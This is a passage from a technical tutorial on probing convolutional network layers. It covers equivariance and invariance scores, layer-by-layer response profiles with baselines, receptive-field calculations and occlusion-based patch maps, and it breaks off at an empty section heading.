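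Much of the large response in layer 1 probably came from features changing position. The layer's output has 96 feature maps of 55 by 55 entries, with a total stride of 4, so shifting the image by four pixels moves every feature by one entry. Zeiler and Fergus compared the activations without aligning them, so even a perfectly equivariant layer would have produced a large distance. Layer 7 is fully connected, so it has no grid for features to move across. The distances in the two layers also have different scales, so the shapes of the curves are more reliable evidence than the sizes of the distances. The distance jumps suddenly in layer 1 and rises gradually in layer 7.

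The training data may explain why rotation was different. Zeiler and Fergus trained the network on mirrored copies of the photographs and on crops from the centre and corners of each one, which placed the same object at positions up to 32 pixels apart. They didn't train it on rotated copies.

The experiment used only five images, and comparing two layers can't show where in the network the change happens. It is still a good example of how a finding depends on the layer. In another test from the same paper, covering an eye changed the layer-5 features of different dogs more consistently than covering a random spot did, but in layer 7 the two effects were almost equally consistent.

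### SEIS: separate scores for equivariance and invariance

If the response shrinks with depth, the features may have stopped changing or may have stopped carrying the information. The Subspace-based Equivariance and Invariance Scores (SEIS) of Lin and colleagues address this ambiguity with two scores per layer. The equivariance score measures how well the activations for the original images linearly predict those for the transformed copies. The invariance score measures whether the predictive features have also stayed in the same places.

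#### How the scores work

For a batch of $b$ images and a layer with $c$ channels of $h$ by $w$ entries, SEIS arranges the activations in a matrix $A$ with $hw$ rows and $bc$ columns. Each row is a position in the feature map, and each column is one channel's feature map for one image, written out as a list. With 2 images, 3 channels and maps of 2 by 2 entries, the matrix has 4 rows and 6 columns. The activations for the transformed copies form a second matrix, $A'$. If a feature moves, its values move from one row to another.

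Researchers usually apply similarity measures to feature maps by treating channels as features and spatial positions as extra samples. This discards the spatial grid, which a geometric transformation rearranges.

The next step removes minor variation by keeping only the directions that account for 99% of the variance in each matrix. Canonical correlation analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds a weighting $w_1$ of the positions in $A$ and a weighting $v_1$ of the positions in $A'$ such that the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible across the columns. It goes on to find further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until there are $r$ of them. If $\rho_i$ is the correlation of the $i$th pair, the scores are

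$$S_{\text{equiv}} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\rho_i, \qquad S_{\text{inv}} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\rho_i\,\frac{\lvert w_i\cdot v_i\rvert}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

The fraction in the second formula is the absolute value of the cosine similarity between the two weightings. It equals 1 when both weight the same positions in the same way.

Suppose a layer has three positions and four columns, and only the first position is ever active, with the values 1, 4, 2 and 5. If the transformed copies have the same values in the same position, equivariance and invariance are both 1. If the same values appear in the second position instead, the correlation is still 1 but the weightings are on different positions, so equivariance is 1 and invariance is 0. If the values become 4, 5, 1 and 2, which are uncorrelated with the originals, both scores are 0.

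The invariance score can never exceed the equivariance score, because it multiplies each $\rho_i$ by a number no larger than 1. The cosine compares positions only if both weightings refer to the original grid. The 99% step gives $A$ and $A'$ separate coordinates, in which a pure rearrangement of positions could look like no change, so the weightings need converting back to the original grid first.

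#### Testing the scores on known transformations

Lin and colleagues checked the scores on one convolutional layer's activations for MNIST digits. They transformed the activations directly, so they knew the right answer. They used shifts of up to 15% of the map's size, scaling by 0.8 to 1.2, rotations by any angle, and all three combined, and averaged 50 trials for each.

With no transformation, the equivariance and invariance scores were both close to 1. Under every geometric transformation, the equivariance score stayed above 0.85 while the invariance score fell sharply. For random activations, both scores were close to 0. The scores can therefore distinguish features that have moved from features that have become unrelated, at least when the movement is purely spatial.

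They don't work as well when a transformation also moves information between channels. Schlesinger and colleagues tested SEIS on steerable networks, whose channels are designed to mix in a known way when the image rotates. SEIS correctly classed a rotation of the grid as re-encoding but classed the mixing of channels as a loss of information. This happens because each column of the matrix belongs to one channel, so if vertical edges move from channel 1 to channel 2, SEIS compares columns that no longer correspond. In ordinary networks, a low equivariance score could therefore come from information moving to another channel.

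Schlesinger and colleagues also scored pairs of unrelated images, which gave 0.14 for equivariance and 0.08 for invariance, so the chance level isn't zero. It can also vary between layers, because canonical correlations tend to be too high when there are few columns relative to the number of positions, so a baseline from unrelated images is worth computing at every layer.

#### ResNet-18, layer by layer

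For their main experiment, Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on the small photographs of CIFAR-100. The transformed copies combined rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to 5% of the image and scaling by 0.9 to 1.1. Equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose from about 0.11 to about 0.34 in the deepest layers. Both measures settled within the first 10 of 200 training epochs (passes through the training images), and the same trends appeared in ResNet-50 and ResNet-101.

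Someone who recorded only an early layer would conclude that the network follows small movements of the input almost perfectly and has little tolerance for them. The last layer alone would show more tolerance and a much weaker linear relation between the activations for the original and moved inputs.

Part of the rise in invariance may come from the coarser grid. A CIFAR image is 32 pixels wide, so a 5% shift is 1.6 pixels. If the last feature maps have a total stride of 8, as is common in ResNets for images this small, the features should move by only a fifth of an entry. Such a layer could score well on invariance because the movement is too small to show on its grid. Repeating the test with larger shifts would help separate this effect from learned tolerance.

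Training on transformed images raised both scores. Equivariance in the deeper layers rose from about 0.45 to 0.62, and invariance in the deepest layer rose from about 0.28 to 0.41. If all four figures describe the same layer, invariance rose only from 62% to 66% of equivariance. Most of the gain in invariance would then have come from a stronger relation between the activations, and little from features staying in place more.

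Schlesinger and colleagues found a similar benefit with centered kernel alignment, which doesn't have SEIS's weakness with channels. Training on rotated data raised the last layer's score on most of their tasks, including recognising images and predicting fluid flow, but not on colouring black-and-white photographs. They suggest that colouring depends more on texture than on position.

#### Other tasks and architectures

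The network's task also affects the scores. Lin and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 encoder to classify photographs, to label every pixel, or to do both. The encoder trained for both tasks had the highest scores at its last layer, 0.54 for equivariance and 0.22 for invariance. The one trained only to classify had the lowest scores on both measures, although classification is the task that most needs an answer that stays the same when the image is transformed. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the next step, an average over positions, which gives the same result wherever the features are. The feature maps before that average therefore don't need to be invariant. Recording just before or just after it could lead to opposite conclusions.

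The study also compared networks of different designs, all pretrained on ImageNet. ViT is a transformer that divides the image into patches. MLP-Mixer also uses patches, but it combines information with ordinary fully connected layers, first between patches and then between channels.

| Network | Equivariance from first to last layers | Invariance |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 0.94 falling to 0.51 | Low in the middle, 0.14 at the end |
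| EfficientNet-B0 (convolutional) | Relatively high throughout | Rises late, to 0.28 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 0.44, then 0.59, then 0.47 | 0.03 to 0.06 throughout |
| Mixer-B/16 (MLP-Mixer) | 0.36 rising to about 0.60 | 0.03, then 0.12, then about 0.09 |

In the transformer and the Mixer, equivariance rises over the early layers instead of falling, and invariance hardly develops. The patches may explain why equivariance starts low. ViT-B/16 uses patches 16 pixels wide, and a 5% shift of a 224-pixel-wide image is about 11 pixels, which changes what every patch contains without moving that content a full patch along. The transformer's invariance scores are so low that they may be no better than chance, since unrelated images scored 0.08 for Schlesinger and colleagues, though in a different set-up.

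ViT adds a code for each patch's position to its input. Removing, shuffling or randomising these codes without retraining lowered the average equivariance from 0.56 to between 0.45 and 0.47. Invariance stayed at 0.04 or 0.05.

### Does invariance grow with depth?

In the networks above, deeper layers are more invariant to small shifts and changes of scale, but this pattern fails for some other transformations. In Lenc and Vedaldi's channel counts, for example, AlexNet's invariance to turning the image upside down fell with depth.

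#### Deformation and noise

Noise is another exception. In the networks that Tomasini and colleagues analysed, sensitivity to random noise rose with depth, while sensitivity to smooth deformations fell. The scaling rules given earlier follow from a short calculation.

Suppose each layer averages neighbouring entries with a stride of 1. A single bright pixel then spreads into a bump that gets wider at every layer. If the bump's width is $A$ and its total stays at 1, its height is about $1/A$. Its squared length, summed over about $A$ entries, is

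$$A\times\frac{1}{A^2}=\frac{1}{A}.$$

Moving the pixel by one place changes each entry by about the slope of the bump, which is $1/A^2$. The squared change is therefore about $A\times 1/A^4 = 1/A^3$. Dividing this by the squared length of the bump gives the sensitivity to movement, $1/A^2$, so a bump twice as wide is a quarter as sensitive.

After ReLU removes the noise's negative values, averaging turns the rest into a steady background level instead of cancelling it. The squared length of the noise stays roughly constant while that of the bump shrinks as $1/A$, so sensitivity to noise grows in proportion to $A$. Networks that use tanh instead of ReLU keep the negative values, so positive and negative noise largely cancel and sensitivity to noise doesn't rise with depth. Tomasini and colleagues confirmed these predictions by training small networks on their two-pixel images.

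Real networks can also gain tolerance by combining channels. For example, if one filter is a rotated copy of another, the sum of their outputs can stay the same when the image rotates. To separate this from averaging over positions, Tomasini and colleagues randomly reconnected the channels of successive layers in trained VGG networks without changing any filter. This destroys useful combinations of channels but preserves averaging within a filter. Sensitivity to deformation, relative to sensitivity to noise, still fell with depth, though less than before the reconnection, so the networks had been using both methods.

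The filters in a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 support this. Those in layers 2 to 6 became smoother during training, as filters that average over positions should, while those in layers 1, 7 and 8 did not. Reconnecting the channels also made the most difference in layers 1, 7 and 8. The decrease with depth appeared only after training, so depth alone doesn't produce it.

#### Invariance in early layers

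Individual channels can be highly invariant long before the last layers. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) looked for such channels in VGG-19, an idea taken from the brain's visual system. Some brain cells respond to stripes of a certain width and angle wherever the stripes fall, a property called phase invariance. In the standard model of such a cell, two filters respond to stripes at phase $\varphi$ with $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$. The cell adds the squares of these responses, so its output is the same at every phase, because $\cos^2\varphi+\sin^2\varphi=1$.

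The common method of finding the one image that activates a unit most would miss this. A real unit is seldom perfectly invariant, so it still has a single best image, even if it responds almost as strongly to many others. Cadena and colleagues instead generated a set of images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ together, maximising

$$\sum_i y(x_i) + \alpha\sum_i \log P(x_i) + \lambda \min_{i\neq j} d(x_i,x_j).$$

Here $y$ is the unit's activation and $P$ measures how natural an image looks. The last term is the distance between the two most similar images in the set, measured in the activations of the preceding convolutional layer. A larger $\lambda$ makes the images more varied. For each unit, $\lambda$ was set to the largest value that kept the average activation above 90% of its maximum. More varied images at that setting indicate a more invariant unit.

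The most detailed results are for conv3_1, an early-to-middle layer of VGG-19. For all 256 of its units, the distance between the two most similar images could grow at least twofold, and in some cases up to a hundredfold, with activation falling by no more than 10%. Units in a copy of the network with random weights were much less invariant, so most of this invariance came from training.

Some units responded to a texture, such as a grid, wherever its lines fell. Others responded to a shape in a particular place but tolerated small deformations of it. To measure tolerance to position, Cadena and colleagues generated a texture twice as wide as a unit's receptive field and compared the unit's responses to crops of it and to its preferred images. Higher layers tended to be less tolerant of shifts than lower ones, the opposite of the simple rule that tolerance increases with depth. This doesn't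 contradict findings about whole layers and ordinary photographs, because the test used single units and images tailored to them. An average over a layer can easily hide a minority of invariant channels.

ResNet-50, trained on the same photographs, had almost no phase-invariant units in its corresponding layers. A finding about one layer of VGG-19 may therefore not hold at a similar depth in another network.

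#### Colour, and noise in brain scans

Most of these experiments used geometric transformations, but features can also lose information about colour with depth. In *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, Sun (2026) asked whether an image's features alone are enough to calculate what those features would have been if the image's hue had changed. This requires more than being able to read the current hue from the features. Suppose an image has two properties, $u$ and $v$, and a layer keeps only $u$. One can read $u$ perfectly, but if a transformation swaps them, the new value of $u$ is the old $v$, which the layer has discarded.

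Sun tested four pretrained networks with hue changes and with heat diffusion, which blurs an image. In all eight combinations of network and transformation, the transformation became harder to reproduce in the features as depth increased. This resembles the fall in equivariance that SEIS finds in convolutional networks. Sun's result doesn't show that the deep features were invariant to hue, because features can change with hue in a way that no simple calculation reproduces.

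The relationship between a layer's signal-to-noise ratio and accuracy depends on the architecture. In *Signal to Noise Dynamics and Feature Robustness in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Fiorentinos gave several networks MRI slices of brain tumours, with and without added noise. Fiorentinos measured the ratio at each layer by comparing activations in the tumour region with those in the background, and trained a simple classifier on the layer's features to test their usefulness. In VGG-16 and VGG-19, accuracy closely followed the ratio. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, which have many skip connections, were accurate even where the ratio fell or fluctuated. A weak signal at one layer is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy in a network with skip connections.

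### Scanning every layer

The safest approach is to use the forward hooks described earlier to record every layer in the same pass, including the points just before and after each subsampling step and each residual addition. The images, transformations and difference function should be the same at every layer, and the responses need to be normalised before they are compared. The example below uses a hypothetical five-layer network and images rotated by 10 degrees. Each normalised response is the mean difference divided by the average difference between unrelated images at the same layer.

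| Layer | Mean difference | Difference between unrelated images | Normalised response | Normalised response, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.50 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 4.50 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

The raw figures peak at layer 3 only because its activations are large. After normalisation, layer 3 has one of the smallest responses, and the response rises slightly at layer 4 before falling again. Someone looking for a fault would do better to examine what happens between layers 3 and 4 than layer 3 itself.

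The last column comes from the same architecture with random weights. Layer 1 responds equally in both networks, but from layer 2 onwards the trained network is clearly more tolerant. Without this control, it is easy to credit training with a pattern that comes from the images and the architecture. For example, Sun found that in trained networks, an image's features trace a simple, orderly loop as its hue goes round the colour circle. The loop was at least as orderly in an untrained network, where the corresponding score was 0.976, compared with 0.868 after training.

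Testing many layers also makes chance findings more likely. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and ran a standard analysis that tested each part of the scan separately. Some parts appeared to respond because the analysis didn't correct for the number of tests. *Go Figure* (2025) stresses that the study was meant to show the need for this correction, although people often misquote it as evidence that fMRI in general is unreliable.

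*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. Although the model had learned nothing about reviews, some of its internal values correlated, at the usual 5% significance threshold, with whether a film review was positive. Nencka and colleagues recorded 259,744 values, for which that threshold would produce about 13,000 false findings by chance. They avoided this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests.

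The difference between a layer's responses to one particular pair of images is exact, so no such test is needed to show that the layer responded to that pair. The risk arises when someone picks the layer with the largest average response and generalises to other images. Suppose 20 layers have the same true response of 0.30, and each estimate has an independent error of about 0.03 because the number of images is limited. The largest estimate will typically be about 0.36, and chance will determine which layer has it. Errors in neighbouring layers are usually related, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. Choosing the layer on half the images and measuring its response on the other half solves the problem.

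For these reasons, a report should normally give the whole profile, including its baselines and the layers that showed little effect. A single layer is enough only when the question determines which one. For an image search, that is the layer whose features the search compares. For testing whether a change can still influence a classifier's decision, the natural choice is the combined input to the final linear layer. Testing whether a subsampling step breaks shift equivariance requires recording the activations on both sides of that step.

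## Locating the response in the image

A profile across layers shows how strongly each layer responded, but not which part of the image the response came from. A response map shows this by plotting the strength of the internal response at each image position. To make a whole-image map, the experimenter transforms the entire image once and records where the layer's activations changed. To make a patch map, the experimenter transforms one small patch at a time and records how much the layer changes each time. The two kinds of map are easy to confuse because both are usually shown as a coloured overlay on a photograph.

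### Whole-image maps

A whole-image map starts from the paired activations, aligned if the transformation was geometric. Each position in the feature maps has one pair of values per channel, and the next step combines the channels:

$$R(i,j) = \max_c \lvert b_c(i,j) - a_c(i,j)\rvert.$$

Here $a_c(i,j)$ is the activation of channel $c$ at row $i$, column $j$ for the original image, and $b_c(i,j)$ is the aligned activation for the transformed copy. The mean over channels can replace the maximum, with the same trade-off as before between concentrated and widespread changes.

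Suppose a layer has two channels of 2 by 2 entries. The absolute changes have rows (0, 3) and (0, 0) in the first channel, and (1, 1) and (0, 2) in the second. Taking the maximum across channels at each position gives a map with rows (1, 3) and (0, 2). Taking the mean gives (0.5, 2) and (0, 1). The last step enlarges the resulting 2 by 2 map to the size of the image.

Positions that have no counterpart after alignment are best left blank, since a zero would look like perfect stability.

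### Patch maps

For a patch map, the transformation (a blur, a change of colour or a grey cover) applies only to the pixels inside a small square. The network processes this altered copy, and a difference function reduces the layer's activations for the original and the copy to a single number, which is assigned to the patch's position. The patch then moves a few pixels and the process repeats. If patches overlap, each pixel can take the average of the values for all patches that covered it. These transformations are photometric, so the maps need no alignment.

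The two methods can give different maps for the same transformation, even in the toy network. Each row of its input is 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. Halving every pixel value halves both edge responses after ReLU, so each row of the whole-image map is 0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0, with one value for each of the layer's seven columns.

If we instead halve one column of pixels at a time and record the maximum difference, the patch map for the eight columns is 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5. The 0.5 for column 1 comes from an edge that the patch created. Halving that column alone puts a step from 0.5 to 1 in a plain white area, and the second filter responds to the step. Dimming the whole image creates no such edge.

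Positions in the two maps also mean different things. A bright spot in a whole-image map marks layer entries that changed, though the cause could lie anywhere in their receptive fields. This map therefore shows where a rotation disturbs a layer. A patch map shows which parts of the image the layer depends on, because its bright spots mark the pixels that caused a change, wherever in the layer that change occurred.

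### The cost of a patch map

A whole-image map takes two passes through the network. A patch map takes one for the original image and one for every patch position. A 32-pixel patch moving in steps of 8 across a 224-pixel image has

$$\frac{224-32}{8}+1 = 25$$

positions in each direction, or 625 in total. Halving the step to 4 pixels raises this to 2,401.

Forward hooks can record every layer's activations in the same pass, so mapping all the layers takes no more passes than mapping one. Storage is a bigger problem, because the first-layer activation tensor described earlier has about 3.2 million entries, and 625 such tensors would take up 8 gigabytes. Computing the difference right after each pass and then discarding the activations avoids this.

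MathWorks' ready-made *occlusionSensitivity* function uses coarser settings, with a default patch 20% as wide as the image and a step of 10%. On a 224×224-pixel image, this gives a 45-pixel patch and a 22-pixel step, so the full patch fits in 81 positions. The function can map any channel of any layer by measuring the change in that channel's total activation.

### Why an enlarged map looks too precise

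A deep layer has a coarse grid, and each of its entries depends on a large part of the image. The receptive-field formula given earlier can also be worked out one layer at a time, which is easier for a long network. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) gives the standard version:

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l-1)\,j_{l-1}, \qquad j_l = j_{l-1}\,s_l.$$

Here $r_l$ is the width of the receptive field at layer $l$, $j_l$ is the total stride, $k_l$ is the filter or pooling width, and $s_l$ is the layer's own stride. Both $r_0$ and $j_0$ are 1, because a pixel depends only on itself. These are the results for the first layers of VGG-16:

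| Layer | Width $k$ | Stride $s$ | Receptive field $r$ | Total stride $j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 | 1 |
| Convolution 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 | 1 |
| Pooling 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 + 1 × 1 = 6 | 2 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 + 2 × 2 = 10 | 2 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 | 1 | 10 + 2 × 2 = 14 | 2 |
| Pooling 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 + 1 × 2 = 16 | 4 |

The values match those that *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2014) lists for the whole network. By the last convolutional layer, the receptive field is 196 pixels wide and the total stride is 16.

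The calculation also works backwards from a layer to the image. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025) uses $r_{l-1} = s_l r_l + (k_l - s_l)$, starting from a single entry. For an entry in the second pooling layer, this gives widths of 2, 4, 6, 12, 14 and finally 16 pixels.

Enlarging a map to the size of the image hides the width of each entry's receptive field. The second pooling layer has 56 columns for a 224-pixel image, so each entry becomes a block 4 pixels wide. Counting from zero, entry 10 fills pixel columns 40 to 43, but it depends on columns 34 to 49, according to the formulas in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. In the last convolutional layer, each entry becomes a block of 16 by 16 pixels, while the receptive field of a central entry covers 77% of the image. Smooth interpolation makes the map look finer but adds no information.

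A patch map avoids part of this problem because its values correspond to patch positions rather than entries in the layer's grid. With the settings above, it has 25 by 25 values even for a layer of 14 by 14 entries. Its precision depends on the patch width. A patch $p$ pixels wide overlaps a receptive field $r$ pixels wide at $r+p-1$ horizontal positions, so a 32-pixel patch can affect a first-layer entry from 34 positions, although that entry's receptive field is only 3 pixels wide.

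#### The effective receptive field

The recursion gives an upper bound on the area that can influence a response, but most of the influence comes from a smaller area. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains this by counting paths. After two layers of filters three entries wide, the five pixels in the receptive field have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths to the output. After three layers, the counts are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. With equal weights, a pixel's influence is proportional to its number of paths, and the distribution of influence across pixels approaches a bell curve as layers are added. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical receptive field grows linearly.

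The effective receptive field is the area of the image that noticeably influences a unit's response. In one network that labels street scenes pixel by pixel, it was about 100 pixels wide before training and 150 after. The theoretical receptive field was 505 pixels wide.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, had already found a similar gap using patch maps. For each unit, they took the images that activated it most and covered them with an 11-pixel square of random pixels in steps of 3, which produced about 5,000 copies of each image. They recorded the change in the unit's activation for each copy, centred the resulting maps on the unit's position and averaged them. The widths in pixels for a network trained to recognise scenes were:

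| Layer | Theoretical width | Measured width |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling 1 | 19 | 17.8 |
| Pooling 2 | 67 | 37.4 |
| Convolution 3 | 99 | 52.1 |
| Convolution 4 | 131 | 60.0 |
| Pooling 5 | 195 | 72.0 |

A network trained on ImageNet gave almost the same widths. Enlarged maps are therefore less misleading than you would expect from the theoretical sizes, but an uncertainty of about 70 pixels is still much larger than one enlarged block. The measured widths are averages over strongly activating images, so a particular entry may depend on pixels farther away.

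### The occlusion experiments of 2013

Zeiler and Fergus made early patch maps of a hidden layer to find out whether their network recognised objects or only the surroundings. They slid a grey square over photographs and, at each position, recorded the probability of the correct class and the total activation of the layer-5 feature map that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

In the first of three examples, a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face lowered both the layer-5 map's response and the class probability, and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". In the second, a picture of a car, the layer-5 map depended mostly on some lettering, but the class probability depended mostly on a wheel. In the third, the layer-5 map responded to people's faces, while the class probability depended on a dog. A patch map of one strong channel can therefore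 highlight something that matters little to the prediction.

Like the signed mean, total activation can miss a response when increases and decreases cancel. *Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector* (2017) avoids this by summing the absolute changes within each channel, which gives one map per channel.

#### Covering the same part of different dogs

The experiment with covered dogs mentioned earlier tested whether covering the same part of different animals changes the features in the same way. Zeiler and Fergus took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the left eye, the right eye, the nose or a random part of each dog. For each photograph, they subtracted the features of the covered version from those of the original and kept only the signs of the differences. They measured how often the signs disagreed between two dogs. For example, if the differences are (2, −0.5, 1) for one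 dog and (0.1, −3, −2) for another, the signs disagree in one of three places. Less disagreement means a more consistent change.

| Covered part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

Zeiler and Fergus concluded that layer 5 matches corresponding parts to some degree. They suggested that the difference shrinks in layer 7 because the upper layers serve to distinguish breeds.

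The evidence is clearer for the eyes than for the nose, whose range overlaps with that of the random parts. Position may explain some of the layer-5 result. When dogs face the camera, their eyes tend to be in similar places in the picture. Layer 5 still has a spatial grid, so covering the eyes would change similar entries even if the network did not represent eyes. Covering random patches at matching positions in all five photographs would have tested this.

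### Filling the patch with plausible content

A grey square removes what was there, but it also adds a grey square. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, instead replaced each patch with several plausible alternatives and averaged the results. Their method, prediction difference analysis, works for hidden units as well as for predictions. If $z(x)$ is a unit's activation for the image, the activation difference for a patch $w$ is

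$$\mathrm{AD}_w = z(x) - \mathbb{E}\big[z(x') \mid \text{pixels around } w\big],$$

where $x'$ is the image with new content in the patch. If a unit's activation is 4, and three replacements give 1, 2 and 3, the activation difference is 4 − 2 = 2. A positive value means that the original content raised the activation, and a negative value means that it lowered it.

Zintgraf and colleagues used patches of 10 by 10 pixels and drew ten replacements for each from a multivariate normal distribution, conditioned on the surrounding pixels in a 14 by 14 square. Testing every possible patch position in a 224-pixel image requires about 460,000 passes, compared with 625 for the grid above. One image took an average of 20 minutes with AlexNet, 30 with GoogLeNet and 70 with VGG. The first version of the method, in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling, 2016), drew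 twice as many samples and took half an hour, one hour and five hours, respectively.

One study mapped three layers of GoogLeNet by computing a map for every unit in a channel and averaging the maps. In the first layer, the channels responded to simple patterns such as edges. In a middle layer, one channel responded mostly to animals' eyes and another mostly to the background. In the last convolutional layer, only a few channels responded to a given image. These observations come from looking at selected pictures and were not tested numerically.

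A realistic replacement for a patch of blue sky surrounded by more blue sky will also be blue, so the activation hardly changes even if the unit depends heavily on sky. A low value therefore can't show that a unit ignores a region. Zintgraf and colleagues consider the small change an advantage, because such pixels are redundant.

### Occlusion and augmentation in deep feature space

*Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (Valois, Niinuma and Fukui, 2023) combines patches with augmentations, which are random changes, such as to colour or angle, that engineers apply to training images. Its method, OSA-DAS, compares the feature vectors that enter the classifier's final layer.

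OSA-DAS makes 32 augmented versions of an image and finds the main directions along which their feature vectors lie. It then covers a 64-pixel square of the image, applies augmentations again and finds the main directions for the covered versions. The score for the square depends on the angles between the two sets of directions. If each set has a single direction and the angle between them is $\theta$, the score is $1-\cos^2\theta$, which is 0 when the directions coincide, 0.75 at 60 degrees and 1 at a right angle.

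The test used the ImageNet validation set with ResNet-50 and two transformers. The deletion score tracks the class probability as the most important pixels are removed, and the insertion score tracks it as they are added. Minimal size is the share of the image that must be added, in order of importance, to bring the feature vector very close to its original value.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Minimal size (lower is better) |
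|---|---|---|---|
| Plain occlusion | 0.328 | 0.549 | 0.251 |
| OSA-DAS | 0.331 | 0.539 | 0.231 |

OSA-DAS also had a higher combined score than plain occlusion, 0.901 to 0.880, but only because of minimal size, a measure that Valois and colleagues themselves introduced. Plain occlusion did slightly better on the two established measures. These somewhat favour it because they use class probability, which OSA-DAS ignores.

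Removing augmentation made the method's combined score much worse. But augmentation requires a lot of computation, because one map with 256 squares and 32 augmentations takes more than 8,000 passes through the network. It also doesn't remove the problem of an unnatural fill, since the covered pixels are still set to zero.

### A soft-edged patch

A more recent method fades small areas of the image towards the local average brightness. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) used it in *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image–Neural Latent Representation Alignment* to see which parts of an image shaped the 16 by 64 feature map of a network trained to match images with recordings from the visual cortex of mice. The fading was complete at the centre of each patch and weakened outwards along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 pixels, so the patch had no sharp edge. They moved the patch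 in steps of 2 pixels and measured the change in the feature map with cosine distance and with structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns.

They stretched each map so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest became 1, then counted the separate regions above 0.6, finding about six per image on average. Stretching makes the maps' shapes easy to compare, but it hides the strength of the response. A map with values from 0.001 to 0.002 can look the same as one with values from 1 to 2, and both will have at least one region above 0.6. The original range should therefore appear beside any stretched map.

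### False responses from patch size

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that large patches can remove several features at once, while small ones can amplify noise. Similarly, Zintgraf and colleagues found that replacing a single pixel had a measurable effect but produced maps that were hard to interpret, while very large patches made the maps blurry.

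Small patches can also miss a response altogether. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that occlusion measures a patch's contribution only when the rest of the image is intact. Suppose an activation equals the larger of two responses, one to the left eye and one to the right, and both are 1. Covering either eye alone leaves the activation at 1, so the patch map is zero at both eyes, even though covering both together lowers the activation to 0.

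Repeating the map with patches of, say, 16, 32 and 64 pixels is a good way to check whether the response depends on one feature or several. A response to a single feature should stay centred on the same place and spread out as the patch grows. A response that appears only with large patches suggests that any of several features can produce it. Covering pairs of small areas at the same time can confirm this.

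### False responses from the fill

A grey patch barely changes the pixels of a grey road but greatly changes those of a white shirt, so the shirt may look more important for that reason alone. Mapping the pixel change under each patch shows which regions this could have affected.

The colour of the fill can also change the result. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) covered about half of each of 80 photographs with stripes. The stripes were black, a colour from the object or a colour from the background. Older convolutional networks such as ResNet and VGG recognised the fewest objects behind black stripes and the most behind background colours. People did slightly worse with background colours than with black.

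King and colleagues also compared maps from inside ResNet-101, using Grad-CAM++, which highlights the positions that contribute most to the predicted class. They measured how much of the most active fifth of the original map remained in the most active fifth after covering:

| Layer | Black | Object colour | Background colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50.2% | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| Middle | 51.4% | 51.1% | 55.1% |
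| Final | 58.3% | 68.1% | 70.1% |

The colour of the stripes made little difference in the early layer and much more in the final one. These figures come from only the 18 images that the network classified correctly in every condition, and the final-layer values varied by about 15 percentage points between images.

A network can respond more to a mask than to what the mask hides. In an example from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), masking any small part of an image made convolutional networks predict the wrong class. A patch map with high values everywhere, including over plain background, points to this problem. According to *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), a mask's shape can also reveal the class if it follows the outline of an object such as an obelisk or a pair of sunglasses, especially when the mask's colour is close to the object's.

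The main check is to repeat the map with different fills, such as the image's average colour, a blurred version of the patch and sampled content. Positions that stand out with every fill are the most trustworthy. Looking at the altered pixels also helps. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) added slight noise to 5-pixel patches and then clipped the values to between 0 and 1. The images had been normalised so that an average pixel was 0, so clipping turned every darker-than-average pixel into the average colour, and the patches partly covered the image instead of adding noise to it.

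### False responses from the edges of the patch

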